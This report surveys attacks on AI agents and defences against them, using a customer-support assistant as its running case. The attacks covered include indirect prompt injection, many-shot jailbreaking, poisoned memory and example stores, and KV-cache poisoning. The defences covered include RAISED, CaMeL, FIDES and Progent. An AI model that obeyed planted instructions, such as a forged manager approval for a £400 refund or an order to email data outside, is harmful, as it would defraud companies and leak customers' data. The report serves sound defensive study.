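On Gemma, SecAlign++ and RAISED stop attacks equally well, but the agent completes more tasks with RAISED. The difference is larger on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tool outputs may also contain instructions that the agent must follow. Gemma completed 62% of AgentDyn tasks with no defence, 60% with RAISED and 46% with SecAlign++, and both defences kept attack success below 2%. Parsing reached similar attack rates, but it lowered gpt-oss-120b's task completion by 13 percentage points, whereas RAISED lowered Gemma's by one. This comparison is rough because the models differ, but the gap is wide.

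Dhouib and colleagues tested RAISED only against fixed attacks, written without reference to the model under test. Earlier training methods also looked strong against fixed attacks, so an adaptive test could overturn the results. Using RAISED also requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents its model has to rely on whatever training the developer did.

That training appears to be improving. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer open model, had an attack success rate of only 5.8% on AgentDojo before RAISED and 0.9% after.

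### How well do current models resist?

Gray Swan, a security company, holds public competitions in which people try to get leading models to follow planted instructions. It worked with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States and with model developers to turn the results into a benchmark. The benchmark has 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. In each scenario, a successful attack causes irreversible harm, such as leaked data or an unwanted payment. Each of the benchmark's 1,804 attacks worked on several models.

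Anthropic published results in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of November's Fable 5.2. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without safeguards against injection. The table shows the percent chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
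| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

The best model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in only five of 7,124 runs. Most of the successes came when the model was operating a computer through its screen, where the rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%. The rate for tool use, the category closest to the support assistant, was 0.0%.

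The comparison isn't entirely even. Anthropic's general blocking classifiers were on, and in 23% of runs they routed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. That made no visible difference to the results. Models from other companies ran through their public services, which may include extra protection.

The numbers also depend heavily on which attacks are tested. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark. Gray Swan's data for the September card had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the same model's rate was 4.8%.

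OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to write attacks through self-play. OpenAI says it built the model partly because its latest models had already saturated the commonly used tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures for the next version, which imply failure rates of 0.01% on direct attacks and 2.87% on indirect ones.

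Users can almost never override the developer's instructions to the model, but the same kind of instruction succeeds far more often when it arrives in a web page or a tool response. The second rate is more relevant to a company whose assistant reads tickets.

*GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the German consultancy ctsd, gives OpenAI's larger model, GPT-6 Astra, a failure rate of 8.5% on indirect attacks, compared with 4.8% for Opus 5. The Opus 5 figure matches its Gray Swan result after 15 attempts, so the 8.5% is probably also a 15-attempt figure. If so, it isn't comparable with the 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol, which is presumably based on single attempts, as OpenAI's indirect tests of GPT-5.6 were.

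### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

As with false alarms, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of success per attempt. Five successes in 7,124 runs is a rate of 0.07%, which gives a 1.0% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, the same as Gray Swan found for Fable 5.1. At the 3.77% rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 44% of the time.

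An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. At 0.07% each, the chance of at least one success would be about even if the attempts were independent. They wouldn't be, because the same model would process the same text each time. Most such emails would probably fail in every inbox, and an occasional one would work on many people.

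Attackers who learn from their failures do much better than those who use a fixed set of attacks. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, trained against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then had 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. These results are for models using extended reasoning, with and without Anthropic's probes.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
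|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did best against the competition attacks but does worst here. A company that chose its model from either table alone could easily choose badly.

The independence formula also fails, because it predicts too many breaches. At 2.68% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would breach 99.6% of scenarios, but Shade breached only 27 of 40 with Opus 5. The successes cluster in scenarios where the model is weak, while in the other 13 all 200 attempts failed. An average over many scenarios is therefore a poor guide to the risk for any particular assistant, and the support company would have to run such a test on its own tickets and tools.

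VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model used extended reasoning and operated a computer through its screen, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts. A few months later, however, Shade succeeded against the newer Opus 5 in 27 coding scenarios. The most likely explanation is that the attacks had improved.

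Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact task and risk discovery with every try. A company can make repeated attempts harder and riskier by limiting how many tickets a new account may file and having someone look when several oddly worded ones arrive together. An attacker who gets five attempts is much worse off than one who gets 200.

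### False facts and instructions the user wants followed

All three approaches depend on an injected instruction looking out of place among data, so they can miss a false fact, which doesn't look out of place. Yu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send a payment to Doctor John. The agent looks up the doctor's address and finds a planted line that gives the attacker's instead. The planted address has the right format, so ParseData passes it on. CheckTool doesn't catch it either, because the user asked for a payment and the agent makes no unexpected tool call.

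The kettle ticket has the same weakness. A customer could type the number of someone else's more expensive order, which would also be eight digits long. The remedy is to take the value from a source the attacker can't write to, for instance by looking up orders from the customer's account and ignoring the number in the ticket. A payment to a new payee may have no such source, in which case the agent would have to ask the user.

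A low score on the injection benchmarks doesn't mean that a model resists false facts. In Gray Swan's scenarios, only harmful actions count as failures, so an assistant that told every customer about a false two-year refund window would pass.

The other hard case is text that the user wants the agent to obey. Someone who tells a coding agent to follow the setup steps on a web page lets whoever wrote the page decide part of what the agent does. RAISED handles this well when an attacker adds a sentence to a legitimate page, because there is a clean version to imitate, but no such version exists if the attacker wrote the whole page.

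An attack can closely resemble legitimate guidance. Khan's bug report for Cline and the fake Python site both offered a fix for an error. RAISED trains models to follow a tool output that offers a way to recover from a failed step, which could make them more willing to accept fixes like these. The published tests don't show whether it does. The obvious next experiment is a trial with pages written entirely by an attacker.

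## What can a bad entry in a store of examples or memories do?

Suppose the support assistant imitates solved tickets, and in one of them an employee refunded a kettle without looking up the order because she knew the customer. The assistant may then skip the lookup too.

### An example sets a policy

The assistant would do this through in-context learning, in which a model infers from its context how to behave, with no change to its parameters. A document contains claims that the model can compare with other claims or ignore, while an example shows a way of acting. A help article and a solved ticket may both mention that refunds take five days, but the ticket also shows which checks staff made first and which they skipped.

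The same ability can undo safety training. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) describes how a few examples can make a model less safe or safer. For Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), researchers wrote prompts containing up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by a real harmful question.

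With a handful of exchanges, the model still refused. Beyond a certain number, harmful answers became more common, following a power law, so each doubling of the number of examples weakened the model's resistance by the same proportion. Models learned harmless tasks from examples along the same kind of curve, so the attack probably relies only on ordinary in-context learning. Fine-tuning the model to refuse such prompts only increased the number of examples required. Classifying and altering the prompt before the model received it worked better, and in one case cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

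Later work suggests that the number of harmful examples is less decisive than it seemed. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) found that long runs of harmless examples could also weaken safety, so part of the effect comes from the length of the context. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the internal activations of two small models for one fixed harmful question. The activations were grouped with those of harmful requests when one harmful example preceded the question, but with those of harmless requests when 16 did.

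Chen and colleagues explain this as a kind of temporary fine-tuning. To a first approximation, N examples shift the activations by

Δ ≈ (1/N) Σ sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the shift that one small training step on example i would cause. This is an average, so it can account for the direction of the movement but not for why more examples move the activations further. The defence they derive from it adds a single example of a refusal after the user's question, and they report that it substantially reduces attack success without retraining. It is cheap, but an example of refusing a dangerous request is unlikely to get an assistant to look up an order.

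### The same answers as examples and as documents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether harmful text in the context is enough to change a model's behaviour, or whether the model has to take it as something to imitate. They used ten separate sets of eight answers that gave reckless financial advice, and presented each set in two ways. In one version, each answer followed a user's question, and the context ended with an open slot for the model's response. In the other, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts from documents, without the questions. They then repeated the experiment with dangerous advice about extreme sports.

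The model then answered 64 other questions, many about wishes, philosophy or creative writing. Liu and colleagues were looking for emergent misalignment, in which a narrow kind of bad behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers, and a coherent answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the financial examples led to misaligned answers 30.6% of the time, while the same text presented as documents did so 0.6% of the time, a gap of 30.0 percentage points. For sports, the gap was 31.6 points. All ten sets showed a gap in the same direction for both subjects, and the gap barely shrank when the researchers dropped every question close to money, danger, health or crime. One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. The model advised cutting off all contact with friends and family at home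 when it had seen the examples, but suggested learning a few phrases and building connections gradually when it had seen the documents.

In a further test, all the texts were documents, and some prompts told the model to continue the documents' pattern of behaviour. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

| Advice in the documents | Told to continue the pattern | Finance | Sports |
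|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | No | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Harmful | Yes | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Safe | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Safe | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Gemini gave misaligned answers only when it was given harmful text and invited to continue it. Question-and-answer formatting alone was not enough, since Gemini gave no misaligned answers when a label presented the harmful pairs as negative examples. A company might therefore be able to keep badly handled tickets in its store as warnings, though this result comes from one set of texts and one model.

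For some models, it mattered who appeared to have written the text. Liu and colleagues put the harmful answers into message histories, either as the assistant's own earlier replies or as tool outputs, and again asked for more of the same. Gemini gave misaligned answers about half the time in both cases. Grok 4.1 did so 35.2% of the time for finance and 19.0% for sports when the text appeared as its own replies, but less than 2% of the time when it appeared as tool output. A harness that merges tool outputs into the assistant's messages would remove that protection.

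GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers after either the examples or the documents, but with only 32 answers per condition, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. Kimi K2.5 showed a weak effect in a larger run, and a set of open Qwen and Mistral models mostly refused or became incoherent. On Gemini, the financial examples worked best in sets of two to eight and much less well in sets of 32 or more, the opposite of the pattern in many-shot jailbreaking. Liu and colleagues used only one collection of examples for that comparison, so the result could be due to those particular examples.

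They also tested real retrieval, from a corpus with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents. The search returned eight documents per question, and 26% of those returned for finance and 46% for sports were harmful. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of finance answers and 2.6% of sports answers were unsafe. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the behaviour in the documents, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. The spread to unrelated questions was weaker here. It reached 4.5% for finance, which was not statistically significant, and the sports figure is based on only 22 scored answers.

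### A label that would switch the examples off

Liu and colleagues stopped the effect with a system message that marked the block of text as untrusted evidence. They tested two attacks on Gemini, a plain instruction to continue the pattern and a version worded as an official override, and sent identical user messages with and without the system message. Without it, 40–56% of answers were misaligned, while with it, none of 105 answers were misaligned for either attack in either subject.

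The paper doesn't present the message as a general defence against injection. The message changed both the text's label and the priority of the instructions, so the test can't separate their effects. The paper also didn't test any attack optimised against the message. Spotlighting, a similar idea, did little against planted commands on most models.

An example store has a further problem, because the company wants the model to imitate what is in it. A message that stops the assistant from copying bad tickets would presumably also stop it from copying good ones. Liu and colleagues checked that the model could still extract a code from the marked text, but not that it could still learn from good examples. The label therefore suits tickets retrieved for their facts, while tickets used as examples have to be safe before they enter the context.

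### Stores that agents write themselves

Many agents now save notes on users' preferences, past tasks and working procedures. The best-known early attack on these notes is AgentPoison (2024), which plants entries that the agent retrieves when a trigger phrase appears. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports AgentPoison's success rates as 82% for retrieval and 62.6% for the final effect. AgentPoison needs direct write access to the store, but later attacks get the agent to write the entries itself. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes one such attack, Zombie Agents, in which an agent saves instructions from a malicious page while searching the web and follows them later.

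*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways an agent comes to write to memory. It follows an instruction in its context to remember a fact, saves whatever seems useful because its developer told it to, summarises a conversation that has grown too long, or turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, called a skill. An attacker can exploit any of these by planting text in a page or file that the agent reads.

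They tested two open agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. The table gives results for four of their six kinds of attack, as percentages. Each "stored and used" figure is the share of attacks that reached memory multiplied by the share of those that affected a later session.

| Planted text | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, stored and used | HERMES, stored | HERMES, stored and used |
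|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18.3 | 8.1 | 42.7 | 36.8 |
| False fact | 8.3 | 0.5 | 64.5 | 27.2 |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7 | 3.7 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| Extra step in a task that becomes a skill | – | – | 58.3 | 36.0 |

The invented record is most like a bad solved ticket. It describes a task, the approach and a good outcome in the format the agent uses to record its own experience. HERMES saves to memory more readily than OpenClaw and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches memory only when the model decides to. OpenClaw can't write skills, so the last attack doesn't apply to it.

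Injection detectors miss many memory attacks. PromptArmor, the best of four detectors tested, flagged 84% of the attacks with telltale wording, such as a command to remember something, but only 43% of those without it, including invented records. Its false-positive rate was 1%. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection rate for attacks without telltale wording from 18% to 47%, but also raised its false-positive rate from 0.3% to 5.3%.

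### Why one entry can affect many later tasks

A planted memory can return whenever a similar task comes up, while a planted web page affects an agent when the agent reads it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured this by adding one malicious text to one tool output in the first session of a series. The agent, running GPT-5.6 Luna, then continued with ordinary tasks. Every session started with a fresh context and whatever the memory system retrieved, so the text could affect later sessions only through memory.

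They tested five memory systems, first with a plain text and then with one that another model had refined for that system. The table shows, in percent, how often the agent carried out the attacker's goal after the first session.

| Memory system | Later tasks, plain text | Later tasks, refined text | Runs with at least one, plain text | Runs with at least one, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
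| A-MEM | 21.0 | 44.0 | 45.7 | 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 7.8 | 9.3 | 24.7 | 30.1 |
| Letta | 15.3 | 46.3 | 16.7 | 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 7.9 | 21.0 | 14.5 | 39.8 |
| Memora | 20.4 | 29.8 | 38.7 | 66.7 |

Graphiti did best, although it nearly always stored the malicious text. Its search returns short facts about how things are related instead of the original passages. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, those facts did not include the attack.

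Refining the text could also make the attack harder to notice. With refined text on Mem0, the share of runs in which the agent misbehaved in the first session, when the text arrived, fell from 21.0% to 9.7%, while the share of later tasks affected rose from 7.9% to 21.0%. Staff who checked only that first session would often have found nothing wrong.

The text also multiplied, because an agent that acts on a bad memory may save a record of what it did, and that record is a second bad memory. With the refined text on A-MEM, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved malicious material retrieved at least one such record. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

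Harmless entries already in memory give some protection. In a harder test that mixed four kinds of work and began with about 48 harmless conversations in memory, the attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none on Letta. It still succeeded at least once in 45% of the runs on Memora. A new store with few entries is probably the most vulnerable.

A bad entry can do harm even if no attacker planted it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents copy stored records of similar tasks, so saving a wrong result leads to more wrong results. When the researchers added errors to a driving agent's initial memory, its performance dropped quickly within 500 runs, even though it saved nothing new. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) examines how an agent that draws general lessons from its records can write the error into those lessons too.

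A bad ticket will spread if it leads to more than one new bad ticket on average. Suppose that over the next 1,000 cases the search returns it for 1%, the assistant copies its mistake in 30% of those, and half of the resulting tickets enter the example store. Each bad ticket then produces 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5 new ones, so their number grows, at least until they begin to compete with one another for places in the results. If a reviewer admits only one in five of the resulting tickets instead of half, each bad ticket produces 0.6 new ones, and the error dies out after about 1.5 further tickets on average. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that a review can contain a mistake without catching every copy.

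### Reasoning that the system has deleted

Some systems save the model's written reasoning on one problem and reuse it on the next. To avoid processing the text again, they can keep the model's key-value cache, the internal numbers it computed for each token. Each token's numbers depend on all earlier tokens, including any the system later deletes.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) describes an attack carried out through an ordinary chat. The attacker leads the model to produce misleading reasoning and then a normal-looking response with the wrong answer. The system discards the reasoning but keeps the response and its cache, which the reasoning has already influenced. When the same question came up again, three small models gave the attacker's answer 40–79% of the time. With different questions from the same group, they did so 16–46%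 of the time. The lower half of that second range is hard to interpret for the multiple-choice science questions, because the models sometimes picked the attacker's option without any planted cache.

ProtectAI's detector flagged only 1% of the saved responses, but this is weak evidence that the attack is hard to spot. The same detector also missed nearly all the injections in AgentDojo at a strict threshold, and a reviewer who knew the subject might notice the wrong answer. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

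Zhu and colleagues advise checking all the text that contributed to a cache, including the deleted part. When they recomputed the cache from the saved response alone, the attack succeeded less often on every model and dataset. This suggests that a company could take the simpler precaution of storing solved tickets as plain text, which avoids the deleted text's hidden influence but requires processing the tickets each time.

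### Rules for a store of solved tickets

There is little evidence on screening example stores. Most of the relevant experiments concern remembered facts and preferences instead of examples to imitate, and some involve no attack. The term "poisoning" does not always cover attacks on these stores. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, apply it only to attacks on training and fine-tuning. The rules below follow from how the attacks work, but nobody has tested them together on a store like the support company's.

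Only staff should be able to turn a ticket into an example, and the assistant should not add its own work without approval. The closest evidence comes from Dash and colleagues, who found that OpenClaw stored 34% of the planted texts and HERMES stored 67%. They attribute the difference to OpenClaw's more cautious rules for saving, but the agents also differ in other ways.

Someone should review each ticket before the assistant reuses it, and check whether staff handled the case properly as well as whether the text looks suspicious. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how much automatic reviews remove from harmless conversations. A model that checked each message before storage blocked 0.4% of them. A model that checked each memory at retrieval dropped 2.2%, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. A blind audit found that only 2 of 50 sampled drops were justified.

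Neither check measurably reduced answer accuracy, and all four defences together increased token use by 4.5%. Bhowmik tested no attacks, so the study doesn't show whether the reviews would have caught any. It does suggest checking messages at storage, when the reviewer can see the whole message and who wrote it, not just a short extract.

Every example should carry a record of its source, and anything made from it should inherit that record. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that a system which judged trust from the text alone gave high scores to planted claims that sounded confident. Its alternative is

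trust = min(source score, content score).

If the company gives customers' text a source score of 0.3, a well-written ticket with a content score of 0.9 still gets 0.3 overall, and so does the assistant's summary of it. In *Ground Truth First*, a store that recorded outsiders' statements as claims instead of facts led to no false assertions in 42 trials, though the trials used only 14 different questions. Scoring authors by their past behaviour is less reliable. In a test reported in *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), an author's trust score fell by 72% after the author began planting false entries, but it fell gradually, so some of those entries would have got in before the score was low enough to block them.

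Examples should also expire, because refund rules change and an old ticket may show an outdated rule. Expiry would also limit how long a planted ticket lasts, but none of these studies tests it against an attack. Waiting for a bad memory to fade isn't enough, because in the longer runs by Yang and colleagues, its effect weakened over time on four systems but held steady at about 15% of tasks on Letta. A new ticket modelled on an old one should keep the old one's expiry date, or any error copied from the old ticket will outlast it.

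Reviewers have to check sets of examples as well as single ones. Staff may have had a good reason to skip the order lookup in each of three tickets, but together the tickets show the assistant that nobody does lookups. The company could require every set to include at least one ticket that shows the full procedure. This is untested, but it resembles the safe example that Chen and colleagues add. *ICLShield* (2025) describes a tested defence for whole sets, which shifts the balance between the real task and a hidden one planted by an attacker. Its tests did not cover harder material such as medical or financial data.

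Comparing entries with one another is a weaker check, for the same reason as with retrieved passages. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), the A-MemGuard defence, which looks for entries that depart from the consensus, works against a few bad entries but fails when the attacker adds so many consistent forgeries that they become the consensus.

The company also needs a way to remove bad entries after they have been added. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test of seven recovery procedures on 30 planted entries. The score combined the share of bad entries removed, the share of useful material kept and how well the procedure kept bad entries from returning. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1. No automatic procedure could remove a planted instruction from a genuine, trusted entry without also destroying the useful fact beside it,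 so those entries were passed to a person.

Deletion can also leave copies behind. *MemSecBench* (2026) lists repairs that fail to remove the malicious content and repairs that remove good entries along with it. If the company records which examples the assistant had in its context for each case, staff can find and review every ticket it handled with the bad one in context. They should also delete any cache that the model computed from a context containing the bad ticket.

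## What limits the damage when a screen misses an attack?

If the planted note in the kettle ticket gets past the detector and the model treats it as a real instruction, the harm depends on what the assistant can do and whether anything other than the model has to approve its actions.

### Giving the assistant fewer powers

The simplest precaution is to remove tools that a job doesn't need. An assistant that only summarises tickets doesn't need the refund tool, and if the harness doesn't offer that tool, a planted note can't trigger it. CSC's *General AI security for organisations*, guidance from the Isle of Man government, recommends separating read access from write access where possible.

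David C relays a rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. A customer can ask for a refund but can't issue one, so an assistant that has read a customer's ticket could only forward the request to staff. This would stop a refund triggered by instructions planted in the ticket, but it would also stop the assistant from doing much of the work the company bought it to do.

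Progent, a 2025 system, sets permissions more finely. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the tool's name and arguments against a list of rules, such as a maximum refund of £50. A language model can write the rules for each task and revise them as the task proceeds. In its developers' tests, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) tested Progent with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, on eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. But it also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

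They then tried to trick the model that writes Progent's rules by disguising the malicious action as a routine, authorised step. The attack success rate fell to 2.6%. This is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks, because they tried only one hand-written template and suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey.

Permissions guarantee only that forbidden calls don't run, so a planted request for an ordinary £40 refund would still go through.

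### CaMeL: planning before anyone reads the ticket

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, also checks where each argument came from. It extends the Dual LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. That pattern splits an agent into a model that plans and a model that reads. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains the design with short programs like the one below. Suppose an employee asks the support assistant to refund the customer on ticket 318.

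1. The planning model receives the employee's request and a description of the tools, but not the ticket. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python:

```
ticket = get_ticket(318)
amount = ask_reader("What refund is due?", ticket, output=number)
issue_refund(ticket.account, amount)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the ticket and stores it in a variable that the planning model can't see. The program is already complete, so the planted note can't add a step that emails other customers' tickets to an outside address.
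3. The reading model receives the ticket and has to return a number. It has no tools. Suppose the note claims that a manager approved £400, and the reading model returns 400 for a £40 kettle.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The 400 came from the ticket's text, so its source is the customer. The account number came from the company's login system.
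5. Before issuing the refund, the interpreter runs the company's policy for that tool, a short function that allows or denies the call. The policy accepts an amount only from an order record or from staff. This amount came from a customer's ticket, so the interpreter refuses the refund.

The policy would also have refused a correct £40, because it checks where the number came from, not whether it is right. A better program would take the price from the customer's order record, and the policy would allow that refund. If the customer has several orders, though, the program may have to use the ticket to identify the right one, and the customer's text would again influence the amount.

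Without that policy, CaMeL would have paid the £400, since a refund was part of the plan. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper mostly by NVIDIA researchers, identifies this gap in the payment policy that CaMeL used for AgentDojo. The policy restricts who can receive the money but doesn't require the amount to come from a trusted source. If a user asks an agent to repay a friend for flowers and the agent looks up the price online, the policy could allow a payment based on a planted price. It would also block payment of an honest bill if the payee's details appeared only on the invoice.

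*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a policy that covers both the recipient and the amount. Its system also checks the whole program before any of it runs. A model checker, software that examines every path through a program, could reject a plan that issues a refund without first looking up the order. It returns the offending path so that the planning model can repair the plan. CaMeL alone would detect a forbidden step only on reaching it, after running all the earlier ones.

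### What CaMeL costs, and where its guarantee stops

In the original AgentDojo results cited by Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL allowed no successful injections of the kind it was designed to stop. It completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

Later tests found a larger drop in task completion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which a coordinating agent divides the work among four specialists. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because CaMeL sets the plan before reading any data. In some cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued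 without accounting for the change.

On the attack cases generated for *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL had an attack success rate of 2.5% and completed 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove injections, had an attack success rate of 7.5% and completed 90% of tasks. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 40 cases, so one attack may have succeeded against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor. The difference in completed tasks is too large to dismiss because of the small sample.

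CaMeL also needs a planning model that can write working programs. In case studies in *CapLite* (2026), CaMeL with Qwen3-1.7B made 30 model calls without running any tools, and with Granite-4.2-8B it got no program.

CaMeL's central guarantee is that outside text can't add steps to the plan, but that text can still affect which planned steps run. If the program issues a refund when the ticket reports a fault and closes the ticket otherwise, the customer's text determines which happens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model has to write the branches before it sees the screen, and a separate verifier can stop the run if an observation looks tampered with.

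Information can also leak through the program's behaviour. If a secret determines whether the assistant makes a call, an outsider who can see whether the call happened learns something about the secret without receiving any text. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind against their own system, one of which used an error that the attacker could trigger.

The guarantee can fail altogether when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up one agent to read a database, one to send notifications and one to coordinate them, all running CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email a copy to an outside address. The coordinator's program pasted the summary, including that instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated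 the request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and added the email to its plan.

Their fix splits each message between agents into an instruction that the receiving planner can read and a set of variables that it can't. In a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with the fix. The fix lowered task completion on the professional tasks by only a further 3.2 points on average.

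### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a Microsoft design described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), also tracks where values came from, but its planner doesn't have to write a whole program in advance. FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

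When the system combines two pieces of data, it labels the result as untrusted if either piece is untrusted, and as readable only by people who may read both. Suppose Ann and the support staff may read Ann's order, while Ben and the support staff may read Ben's ticket. Only the support staff may read a summary of both, so a policy can stop the assistant from sending it to Ann.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes CaMeL and FIDES as versions of the Dual LLM pattern because both keep untrusted text out of the planner's context. The FIDES planner chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, while the software hides untrusted text in variables. When the planner needs a fact from a ticket, it can send a question with a limited set of answers to a separate model that has no tools. For example, "Does the customer report a fault?" has two possible answers.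 Neither can contain an instruction, though the planted note could still cause the wrong answer. The planner can also read the ticket directly, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks refunds from then on.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion figures below are averages over the benchmark's four applications, and the injection counts leave out successes that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

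| Agent | Tasks completed, no attack (%) | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 84 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 42 | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 61 | 21 |
| FIDES, policy checks | 50 | 0 |

The paper's main claim about usefulness is that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. A company that currently has no checks would see task completion drop by 34 points. Stronger models use the variables better, and with OpenAI's o1 the advantage over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points. Some of the failures are deliberate, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

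The zero in the last row depends on correct labels, which were easy to assign in the test because Costa and colleagues knew the attacks in advance. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. The support company has no list of attacks to consult, so it would have to work out that, for example, customers can type delivery notes into its order records. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed specified well enough how to assign these initial labels.

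### Six patterns for narrower agents

A company whose assistant has a limited job may not need a system as elaborate as CaMeL or FIDES. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text it reads can't trigger a harmful action. The table applies each one to the support assistant.

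| Pattern | How the assistant would work | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Picks from a fixed list, such as "send the returns form", and never sees the result | Get the wrong item picked, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | Fixes its list of tool calls before reading any tickets | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
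| Map-reduce | Gives each ticket to a separate model that returns only yes or no, then combines the answers | Get the attacker's own ticket misclassified |
| Dual LLM | Plans with one model and reads with another, passing values as variables | Change a value, such as an address |
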